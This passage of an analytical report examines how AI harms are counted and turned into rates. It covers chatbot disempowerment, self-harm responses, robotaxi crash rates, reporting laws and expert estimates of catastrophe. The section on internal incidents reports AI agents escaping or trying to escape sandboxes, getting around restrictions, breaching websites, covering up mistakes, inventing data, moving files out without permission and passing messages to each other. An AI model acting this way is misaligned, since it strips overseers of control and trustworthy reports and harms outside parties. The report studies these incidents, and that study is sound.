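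Severe cases of distorted belief, such as Claude confirming a user's conviction that intelligence agencies were following them, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculated that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. They also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief or acted on it. In 0.018 per cent, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and regretting it.

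Sharma and colleagues give a narrow 95 per cent confidence interval for the false beliefs, 0.045 to 0.052 per cent, but it doesn't account for the classifier's errors. To check the classifier, one person labelled 50 conversations. More than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of that person's, but one level on the four-level scale can be the difference between moderate and severe.

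Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure false alarms at this scale. Even if all 50 had been harmless and the classifier had flagged none, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent. Showing with similar confidence that the rate was below 0.05 per cent would take about 6,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. The researchers say their results give a broad picture and should not be treated as precise estimates.

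Change over time was particularly hard to measure because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. The researchers instead used more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from around June 2025. One possible reason is that Claude was making fewer basic mistakes. Users would then have had fewer of these to complain about, and disempowering conversations would have made up more of the rated sample without becoming more common.

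A company can't rely on complaints to find this harm, because users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. People who adopted false beliefs seemed satisfied too, perhaps because they didn't realise the beliefs were false.

### Harms outside the company's view

A company can see what a user typed, but usually not what the user did next. A request to draft a polite letter from a bank looks the same whether the user is writing a novel or planning to defraud a pensioner, and the pensioner is not part of the conversation. This omission is serious because most of the incidents Li and colleagues classified harmed people other than the user.

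Developers have no logs from open models that people download and run on their own computers, and somebody who wants to make fake nude images has an obvious reason to use a model this way. The published results of both Anthropic studies cover only consumer use of Claude, not its use in products that other businesses build.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that such gaps are common. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Developers often don't know how people use their models in other companies' products, unless those companies monitor use and share what they learn. Employers may not know which systems their staff use on personal accounts. Logs can also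 contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

Even the data a company holds may be in the wrong form to measure some harms. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user who became more dependent over several months. Their definition also excludes a loss of skill unless the skill is needed to perceive the world accurately or to judge and act according to one's own values. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without AI assistance therefore might not have counted, even if they had discussed every case with Claude.

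### How companies choose what to measure

A harm is unlikely to get a published rate unless somebody decides to look for it. If companies mostly measure the harms that the news covers, their figures will reproduce some of the bias toward prominent harms that they might have corrected.

The timing of OpenAI's mental health figures somewhat supports this worry. They appeared after a family had alleged that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported on 2 September that OpenAI planned new protections over the next 120 days, and the figures followed on 27 October. The television station KTNV linked its story, *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*, to an earlier one about the family's lawsuit, and noted that the figures came months after an American Psychiatric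 Association study of AI companies.

This sequence would be expected if public attention led OpenAI to publish, but it doesn't prove that it did. OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, so the subject wasn't new to the company. It also had an improved model to announce, which would have been a good reason to release figures in October anyway. The evidence that attention mattered is somewhat stronger for emotional reliance and for emergencies such as psychosis, because OpenAI added these to its standard tests only with the announcement. A proper test would require knowing everything OpenAI measures internally and when it began measuring it, and comparing that with what it chose to publish.

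Anthropic's choices of what to study are more mixed. It used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after launching a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Both were sensible places to look and were already getting attention. Sharma and colleagues studied four conditions that might worsen disempowerment, such as emotional attachment and personal crises, partly because these were "salient in initial analyses" of conversations. That is a better reason than prominence in the news, but it still favours problems that are easy to recognise in a transcript.

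An accurate published rate can still distort a ranking if other harms have no published rate. Raters who see 0.15 per cent beside suicidal planning and a blank beside bad legal advice may assume that bad legal advice is rare, though the blank could equally mean that nobody has tried to count it. One participant in the NIST workshops said "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and Rao and colleagues found the same complaint in the research literature.

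### Tens of thousands of internal incidents

Companies also keep records of what their models do in tests, and these are far larger than the public record. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. For example, models had got around restrictions, hijacked websites or tried to leave a sandbox, a closed test environment.

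That is many times the size of the AI Incident Database, but the internal total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and tests as well as real use. In some of the tests, staff were deliberately trying to make the models misbehave. Mills's sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the incidents. The total is therefore not a count of victims, or of AI incidents as the public databases define them.

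A company's count of incidents depends on how many tests it runs, so it isn't a rate. A company that doubled its testing to be more careful would roughly double its count. According to Mills, AI companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so incidents in a small percentage of runs can add up to a very large number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, it would make 15,000 attempts in a million such runs. But Anthropic had designed the tasks so that the model couldn't complete them without escaping, and there is no reason to expect the same rate in ordinary use.

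Mills concluded that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". The count supports the narrower claim that the companies know of far more misbehaviour than they have described in public. By then, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI had disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in an announcement on 16 September, in which models had covered up mistakes, invented data or moved files onto the open internet without permission. OpenAI also said it would now investigate and report such behaviour.

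Other disclosures that month did involve outsiders. OpenAI's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian agency about the breach. Anyone counting incidents from public sources during that time would have missed the breach.

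A company may not notice what is in its own logs, so even incident counts based on company telemetry can leave out what nobody detected. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, two months before they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### What the reporting laws require

Reporting laws could give governments some of this information even if companies don't want to share it. Mengesha and colleagues summarised the main ones as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. It has different rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The American laws are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

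| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish |
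| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | No duty to publish |

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents specifically. No authority in the EU has to combine the reports that go to different bodies, so even governments might not have a complete European count. Mengesha and colleagues also argue that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

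The American laws are the least useful source of frequencies to show to raters. They cover events that should be extremely rare and leave out the everyday harms for which a rate would be most informative. The European rules apply to many more organisations, and once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, they could produce reports of harms that no journalist would cover. Someone would still have to detect those harms and attribute them to an AI system before anyone could report them.

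It is also unclear how many of the incidents in Mills's article the companies would have to report under any of these laws. The laws seem much more likely to cover an agent that escapes from a test and enters a government website than one that tries to escape and fails. If companies reported only successful escapes, regulators would miss the failed attempts, which could show that a problem was growing before it did any damage.

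The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, as well as report individual events. An accompanying code of practice sets similar expectations for the most capable general-purpose models. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither document specifies how to analyse the data.

Participants in NIST's workshops described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, which suggests that companies have no accepted method to borrow. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in their measurements. Rao and colleagues collected these comments to identify problems, so the comments don't show how widespread each problem is. Competitive pressure also gives companies a reason not to share what they find.

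Even careful companies can publish figures that a rater can't compare. OpenAI counts users per week, while Anthropic counts conversations. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week and only one of those conversations is about suicide, that is 0.1 per cent of users but 0.01 per cent of conversations. A rater who saw these figures attributed to different companies might conclude that one chatbot was ten times as dangerous as the other.

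## From counts to rates: dividing by exposure

Weekly users and conversations are measures of exposure, the amount of opportunity for a harm to occur. Companies can get these figures from their logs, but for most AI harms an outside analyst has only a count of incidents and must estimate exposure from public sources. The count alone can't show whether a technology is becoming more dangerous, because it is the product of exposure, harm per exposure and inclusion probability. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, a factor of about 2.4. Each row of the table uses invented figures that would produce that rise.

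| What changed | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Inclusion probability | Recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People used AI more | × 2.4 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2.4 |
| AI became more dangerous | × 1 | × 2.4 | × 1 | × 2.4 |
| Databases caught more cases | × 1 | × 1 | × 2.4 | × 2.4 |
| Use grew sixfold, but AI became safer | × 6 | × 0.4 | × 1 | × 2.4 |
| Use and press attention grew, but AI became safer | × 4 | × 0.3 | × 2 | × 2.4 |

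These counts fit the second row and the last two rows equally well, even though each use became much safer in the last two. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) nevertheless treats the counts as a sign that deployment is outpacing the ability to make AI safe.

Dividing an incident count by exposure gives harm per unit of exposure multiplied by the probability that a harm enters the records. A rate based on news reports therefore still depends on what journalists cover.

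### A question with a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues, who describe six filters through which harms drop out of the record, also propose a method for estimating exposure and harm separately. The analyst first writes a question in a fixed form: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject and opportunity define the denominator, and the risk event defines the numerator.

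One of their questions is how many Americans, among those arrested on leads from facial recognition, are wrongfully arrested each year because the software misidentified them. If the question instead covered all Americans living in a city whose police use facial recognition, the same wrongful arrests would give a far lower rate. The fixed form requires analysts to state which population they are dividing by.

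The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports
2. a combination of partial sources, such as surveys and company figures
3. a plausible range from experts
4. no estimate, if the experts can't agree or the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom.

An analyst who declines to estimate a rate when data are missing avoids treating the gap as an absence of harm. A rate deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of its two estimates, the incident count and the exposure, so an excellent crash count can't make up for a guess about mileage.

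Finally, the analyst compares the trends in exposure and in harm per exposure.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect those still affected |

If either trend is too uncertain or almost flat, the question is unclassifiable. The labels describe only direction, so a "mitigating" harm can still be enormous, and its total can keep growing if use rises faster than the risk per use falls.

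### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues work through one case in detail. They look at conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and compare the number in 2024 and in 2025 in which the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them.

The count began with the AI Incident Database, where a language model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model also estimated how many harms each entry covered, and these estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

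Almost all of that jump came from two composite entries rather than individual events. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. A third composite entry reported a warning from the American Psychological Association. Of the remaining nine entries, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three were safety tests.

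Counting every entry as one harm wouldn't solve the problem, because some entries cover thousands of victims. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. But OpenAI's statement gave the number of users in distress, not the number of bad answers, so those users belong in the denominator. They appear under 2025 because OpenAI published its figure that year, and their absence from 2024 doesn't show that nobody was in distress then.

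For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues combined public figures. They put the weekly American users of all chatbots at about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15 per cent of users have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share who show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, 50 million weekly users would have 75,000 such conversations a week, or 3.9 million a year.

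The researchers took the share of undesired responses from OpenAI's test results. They used 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent for August and September, and 8 per cent for the rest of the year, as newer models replaced older ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with undesired responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with undesired responses | 60% | 33% |

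The total rose by about two thirds while the rate fell by almost half, so the case counts as mitigating. (The paper gives the change in the rate as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but 3/1.7 is about 1.8. The 0.55 is roughly the inverse.)

To express their uncertainty, the researchers allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Software drew random values within these margins many times and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6 per cent were mitigating, 31.6 per cent were unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent were escalating.

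These percentages are easy to misread. With the rounded figures in the table, the rate falls in roughly 82 per cent of draws and rises in about 14 per cent. The method then moves weight to "unclassifiable" because the direction varies between draws. The margins are also rough judgments, so the decimal places overstate the method's precision.

The draws treat harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If 20 per cent more users were in distress than the researchers assumed, undesired responses would also rise by 20 per cent and the rate would not change. The falling rate therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. User numbers affect it only by giving more weight to the busier months.

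This is the weakest part of the estimate, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for those tests. The true totals could be far below 2.4 million and 4 million. The estimated fall in the rate would still be right if the model's responses in ordinary conversations improved in the same proportion, but a company may improve most on the kinds of conversation it tests.

Applying OpenAI's figures to every chatbot is also a large assumption, but the overall rate falls even if other chatbots did much worse. Suppose a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 took place on other chatbots, which still gave undesired responses 60 per cent of the time. The overall rate for 2025 would then be 42 per cent instead of 33. If those chatbots had given undesired responses every time, it would be 56 per cent.

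An average can still hide rising risk in one group. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, who are also keen users of companion apps such as Character.AI. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or these apps separately.

Yearly totals can also hide changes within a year. Under the researchers' assumptions, there were about 31,000 undesired conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025. The yearly total rose because the number of users grew quickly for months before the safer models arrived. A rater who saw only the yearly totals would think the problem was still growing when, by these figures, it had already shrunk. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

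### Crashes per mile driven

Driverless cars have a natural unit of exposure, the mile, and companies in the United States must report their crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove without a human driver. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers, using police-reported crashes and state mileage data. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes.

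Waymo's own researchers wrote that study, but an outside group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), has since reached a similar conclusion. In its preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

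Getting the count of 64 took much more work than dividing it by the mileage. The federal data contained 1,692 records from all companies, but many were duplicates or updates, which left 977 separate incidents. Teoh and colleagues then removed those that didn't happen on a public road, weren't crashes, or happened while a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

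IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares crashes of similar severity because companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. Of the 736 reported incidents, 372 involved driverless Waymo vehicles. Dividing all 372 by Waymo's mileage would give 7.4 incidents per million miles, making Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. Waymo's rate is lower only when both counts cover crashes of similar severity.

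The results also depend on the place and the company. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate their rates.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried a method that needs no mileage data. It compares how often vehicles strike another from behind with how often they are struck from behind. The second count can stand in for miles if it is roughly proportional to how much the vehicles drive. Human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often, a ratio of 1. For driverless vehicles, the ratio was 0.12 in the more serious crashes, which suggests that they rarely run into the car ahead. The ratio would also be lower if they braked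 so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often, but Jang found no sign of this in the data on rear-end crashes.

### Attacks that nobody counts

For deliberate harms, the exposure is often the number of attempts, and attackers don't publish it. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial organisations suffer data breaches after attacks that use AI. They used annual reports by Verizon, an American telecoms company, which recorded 117 breaches at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next. Across the whole financial sector, breaches rose from 927 to 1,300.

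The drop at large organisations probably reflects changes in who gave Verizon data, and the size of most affected organisations was unknown. The researchers also found no count of failed or undetected attacks, so they judged the question unclassifiable. Even this analysis required them to assume that almost all sophisticated attacks on the sector now use AI, which leaves the question with little to do with AI specifically.

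Deepfake investment scams have a better numerator, but it's incomplete. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's 2024 report had no section on AI, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

The choice of denominator could reverse the trend. The number of American adults online hardly changed, so complaints per person rose by about half. But if scam attempts quadrupled, complaints per attempt fell by more than 60 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempts grew faster than successful scams, but they couldn't measure this and again marked the question unclassifiable.

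They regard attempts as the more meaningful denominator, which makes sense for judging whether people are getting better at spotting scams. For a rater deciding how much scams matter, losses per person seem more relevant, because someone who loses their savings is no better off for having ignored ten earlier scams.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* is less cautious about missing denominators. It estimates exposure to deepfakes from the number of stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight popular deepfake projects. Stars may show roughly when the tools became popular among programmers, but not how many people used them or how many fakes each person made.

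### Whether raters should see totals or rates

Even with perfect data, totals and rates can put harms in opposite orders, as these invented figures show.

| Harm | Uses per year | Harms per million uses | Harms per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines | 1 billion | 5 | 5,000 |
| Hospital software misses a case of sepsis | 1 million | 500 | 500 |

The chatbot causes ten times as many harms, but each use of the hospital software is a hundred times as likely to cause one. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs to know the rate, but a rater deciding which problem deserves more effort should start with the total, which shows how many people are harmed, and then consider severity. If a missed case of sepsis were more than ten times as bad as dangerous advice from the chatbot, the hospital software would cause more harm overall.

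The rate still belongs beside the total, because it helps a rater anticipate how total harm will change as use grows. If hospitals used the software 20 times as often and it became no safer, it would cause 10,000 harms a year, more than the chatbot.

An incident count can also rise while AI makes people safer. At the human crash rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 203 crashes instead of 64. If robotaxis replace human drivers, robotaxi crashes will increase even as total crashes fall. Teoh and colleagues warn that this benefit could shrink or disappear if robotaxis add traffic. The same comparison is much harder for chatbots and self-harm, because nobody knows what each user would have done without the chatbot.

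### When a trend cancels reporting bias

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers because a constant reporting bias cancels out when they compare a harm across two years, so they assume "a fixed measurement protocol".

That assumption fails in their analysis of driverless cars. They found 537 incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles, and their method gave a 91 per cent probability of "mitigating". The researchers had high confidence in the incident counts because those counts came from compulsory federal reports.

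But as Teoh and colleagues explain, the reporting rules changed on 16 June 2025. Companies had previously reported any physical contact, and the new rules set a minimum level of damage closer to the one used for human drivers. If the rate had stayed at 9.4, the 2025 mileage would have produced about 1,760 reports under the old rules. If the cars drove about the same distance each month, the new rules would have had to remove roughly three quarters of the reports after 16 June to explain the whole fall.

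That figure is plausible, since Teoh and colleagues judged 78 per cent of the earlier incidents too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. The new federal threshold differs from their test, and driverless cars may well have become safer. But we can't tell from the counts how much of the fall came from better driving and how much from the new rules.

The mileage is uncertain too. To estimate it for the whole industry, Mengesha and colleagues had to guess Waymo's share, so they averaged the results from two figures: its 49 per cent share of miles and its 68 per cent share of crash reports. The second figure is a good estimate of Waymo's share of miles only if Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which is one of the things a crash rate is meant to measure. The 2025 rate would be about 4 incidents per million miles using only the first figure, and about 7 using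 only the second.

News coverage is even less likely to stay constant. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database with compulsory collision reports in California, month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't produce a clear relationship. When the researchers used each source to classify the state of the risk each month, the two classifications matched barely more often than they would by chance.

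The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database also covers other states and recorded at most four of these incidents in any month. With so few incidents, chance would hide much of a real trend. But a rater looking at the database's chart would face the same problem, and most AI harms have no compulsory reports that would reveal it.

A trend in incident counts can mislead even when the probability of recording each kind of harm stays the same. Suppose a database records half of all dramatic cases and 1 per cent of quiet ones. In the first year, 100 dramatic cases and 10,000 quiet ones produce 50 and 100 entries. In the second year, 200 dramatic cases and 5,000 quiet ones produce 100 and 50. The database gains 150 entries in each year, although the total number of cases has fallen by almost half.

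False alarms don't cancel either, because they add to a count instead of multiplying it. In the earlier example of a classifier for suicidal planning, if the true share of users showing such planning doubled from 0.15 to 0.3 per cent, the flagged share would rise by only about a fifth, from 0.63 to 0.77 per cent.

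## Catastrophic harms with no recorded case

Some of the AI harms that worry people most have no recorded cases, so there is no trend to compare. No incident database contains a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice, or an attack by AI agents that shut down a continent's power supply. A table of frequencies would rank these harms last, because their recorded rate is zero regardless of exposure. The absence of cases is some evidence that a harm is unlikely, but much weaker evidence than a rate of zero suggests.

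### What a count of zero rules out

Suppose a harm has the same probability p of occurring every year, and one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The probability that n years pass without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Analysts usually set a ceiling on p by finding the value at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

highest compatible p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the record for widely used chatbots is about four years long. For n = 4, the ceiling is about 53 per cent a year. A harm with an even chance of occurring each year would have about a 6 per cent chance of not occurring in four years, the same as a coin coming up heads four times in a row. The same record is also compatible with a yearly probability of one in a million, so the ceiling is not an estimate of the harm's probability.

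Surgeons have the same problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three, which puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the risk of death, p, at about 3/n when none of n patients has died. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The rule also treats the logarithm of (1 − p) as −p, which is accurate only when p is small. With few patients the limit on p is large, so the rule becomes inaccurate, and Eypasch and colleagues give it only for n above 30. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Browne (2022) found that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1 per cent of the correct value even when n is as low as 3.

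| Trials without an event | Exact ceiling | 3/n | 3/(n + 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.7% | 75% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 25.6% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 2.9% |

A rater who wants a single best estimate instead of a ceiling needs a prior, which is a view of how likely the harm is, formed before looking at the record. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates. A prior that treats every annual probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible gives an estimate of 17 per cent after four years with no recorded case. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 10 per cent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) therefore recommends a prior that uses all the available information about the event, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

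Combining ceilings also compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains. Suppose neither of two independent harms has occurred in four years. Each has a 53 per cent ceiling on its chance of occurring next year, and combining the two gives a 78 per cent ceiling on the chance that at least one will occur. But four years have passed without either harm, so the combined ceiling should also be 53 per cent. Filling the gaps in a table with ceilings would therefore make the list as a whole look far more dangerous than the evidence justifies.

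### When each year's systems are new

The formula assumes that the years are independent and have the same probability of catastrophe, but AI systems change too quickly for that. Most chatbots in early 2023 answered questions, while agents in 2026 can carry out long tasks on a computer and, as OpenAI's did, break into other organisations' systems. If only the latest year's systems resemble next year's, n is 1 and the ceiling rises to 95 per cent. Safeguards also change, so the true probability may have risen or fallen since 2022, and we can't tell which from the absence of recorded cases.

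Counting conversations instead of years doesn't solve this. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would limit the probability to about three in a billion per conversation. But if people have another billion conversations next year, that limit still allows about three catastrophes on average.

### What MIT's panel estimated

Because incident records offer so little evidence about these harms, researchers often ask experts instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read each other's estimates and reasons, and may then revise their own. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three.

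The study covered 24 risks, and the experts estimated the severity only of those they said they knew about. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. In the main scenario, companies and governments continue as they are and add no further measures against AI risks.

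On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive, design weapons or copy themselves. These abilities could lead to mass harm through misuse, an accident or a system pursuing the wrong goals. The experts thought the figure would fall to about 12 per cent if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

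The study defines catastrophe broadly. The category includes human extinction and more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion with no deaths. The scale also covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. One of its examples of a catastrophe is a loss of power in multiple countries, which arguably describes the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, although AI didn't cause it.

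The result is therefore easy to misreport. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20 per cent risk of AI either acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm that "could kill millions". An expert who expected an AI-assisted cyberattack to cost $150 billion and kill nobody would have contributed to the same figure.

The threshold was partly a matter of judgement. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already seemed to cause that much damage each year. This left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is too large to be "severe" but too small to be "catastrophic". The researchers acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10 per cent.

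The study describes its percentages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A calibrated forecaster's 20 per cent predictions come true about a fifth of the time, but nobody can check this for catastrophes that have never happened. The study's 95 per cent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 per cent, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far all of them might be from the truth.

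The 18 figures can't be combined into an overall risk either, because the total depends on how closely the risks are linked. If they were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If they were so closely linked that one event would count under all of them, the overall chance could be little more than the highest single figure. The researchers expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, but they didn't ask about the joint probability.

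*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, says on its website that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cites dam safety guidelines in support. The panel's estimates are a weaker reason to act than an engineer's estimate for a dam would be, because engineers can use records of past dam failures and physical models of the structure, and the panel had neither for most of its risks.

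### Four clean years against a one-in-five estimate

A clean record barely conflicts with even the panel's highest estimate. If the annual probability is constant, 21.5 per cent over five years is about 4.7 per cent a year:

1 − (1 − 0.215)^(1/5) = 0.047

At that rate, the probability of four years without a catastrophe is 82 per cent. The past four years therefore don't prove the panel wrong, because its own figure makes that outcome the most likely one.

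The record gives only slight support to a more sceptical view. A sceptic might put the five-year probability at 1 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent a year. Four years with no recorded case would then have a probability of 99 per cent, which is 1.2 times their probability under the panel's view. A rater who initially thought the two views equally likely should therefore now give the panel's view a probability of 45 per cent. It would take about 65 years with no recorded case to bring that rater's odds to 20 to 1 in the sceptic's favour.

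Even this comparison overstates how informative the record is, because most of those four years came before the period the panel was asked about, late 2025 to late 2030. The experts may also expect the danger to grow. If the risk roughly doubled each year and still added up to 21.5 per cent, it would be under 1 per cent in the first year and nearly 12 per cent in the fifth. A first year without a catastrophe would then be almost certain, and would provide almost no evidence about the other four.

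### The panel's ranking and the incident ranking

The panel used the same 24 categories that MIT's tracker uses to label entries in the AI Incident Database, so the two rankings can be compared. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the tracker's totals for 10 June 2026, when it held 1,498 incidents in seven broad domains. The table shows the five risks that the panel judged most severe on average, and each one's domain.

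| Risk | Panel's chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Domain in the tracker | Incidents in that domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | Socioeconomic and environmental | 24 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | Malicious actors | 567 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | Socioeconomic and environmental | 24 |
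| False information | 12.8% | Misinformation | 196 |

Two of the panel's top five belong to the domain with the fewest incidents, 24 out of 1,498. The two largest domains seem to match the panel's ranking better, but mostly because they are so broad. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Another page of the tracker reports that there were very few cyberattacks in recent years and that nearly all the incidents in the system safety domain involved AI that didn't work well enough, whereas the panel was much more worried about AI that is too capable.

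Neither ranking shows that the other is wrong, because one is based on harms journalists have reported and the other on harms experts fear. Some of the panel's categories could hardly appear in an incident database. One is competitive dynamics, in which companies or countries race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. If one of those systems crashed a car, the database would record the crash but not the race that led to the system's release.

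The panel's own ranking is also less firm than it looks. The average severity scores of its top five risks ranged from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. When all 272 experts chose the three risks that most concerned them, only 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth, at 21.6 per cent.

### Large losses and histories without survivors

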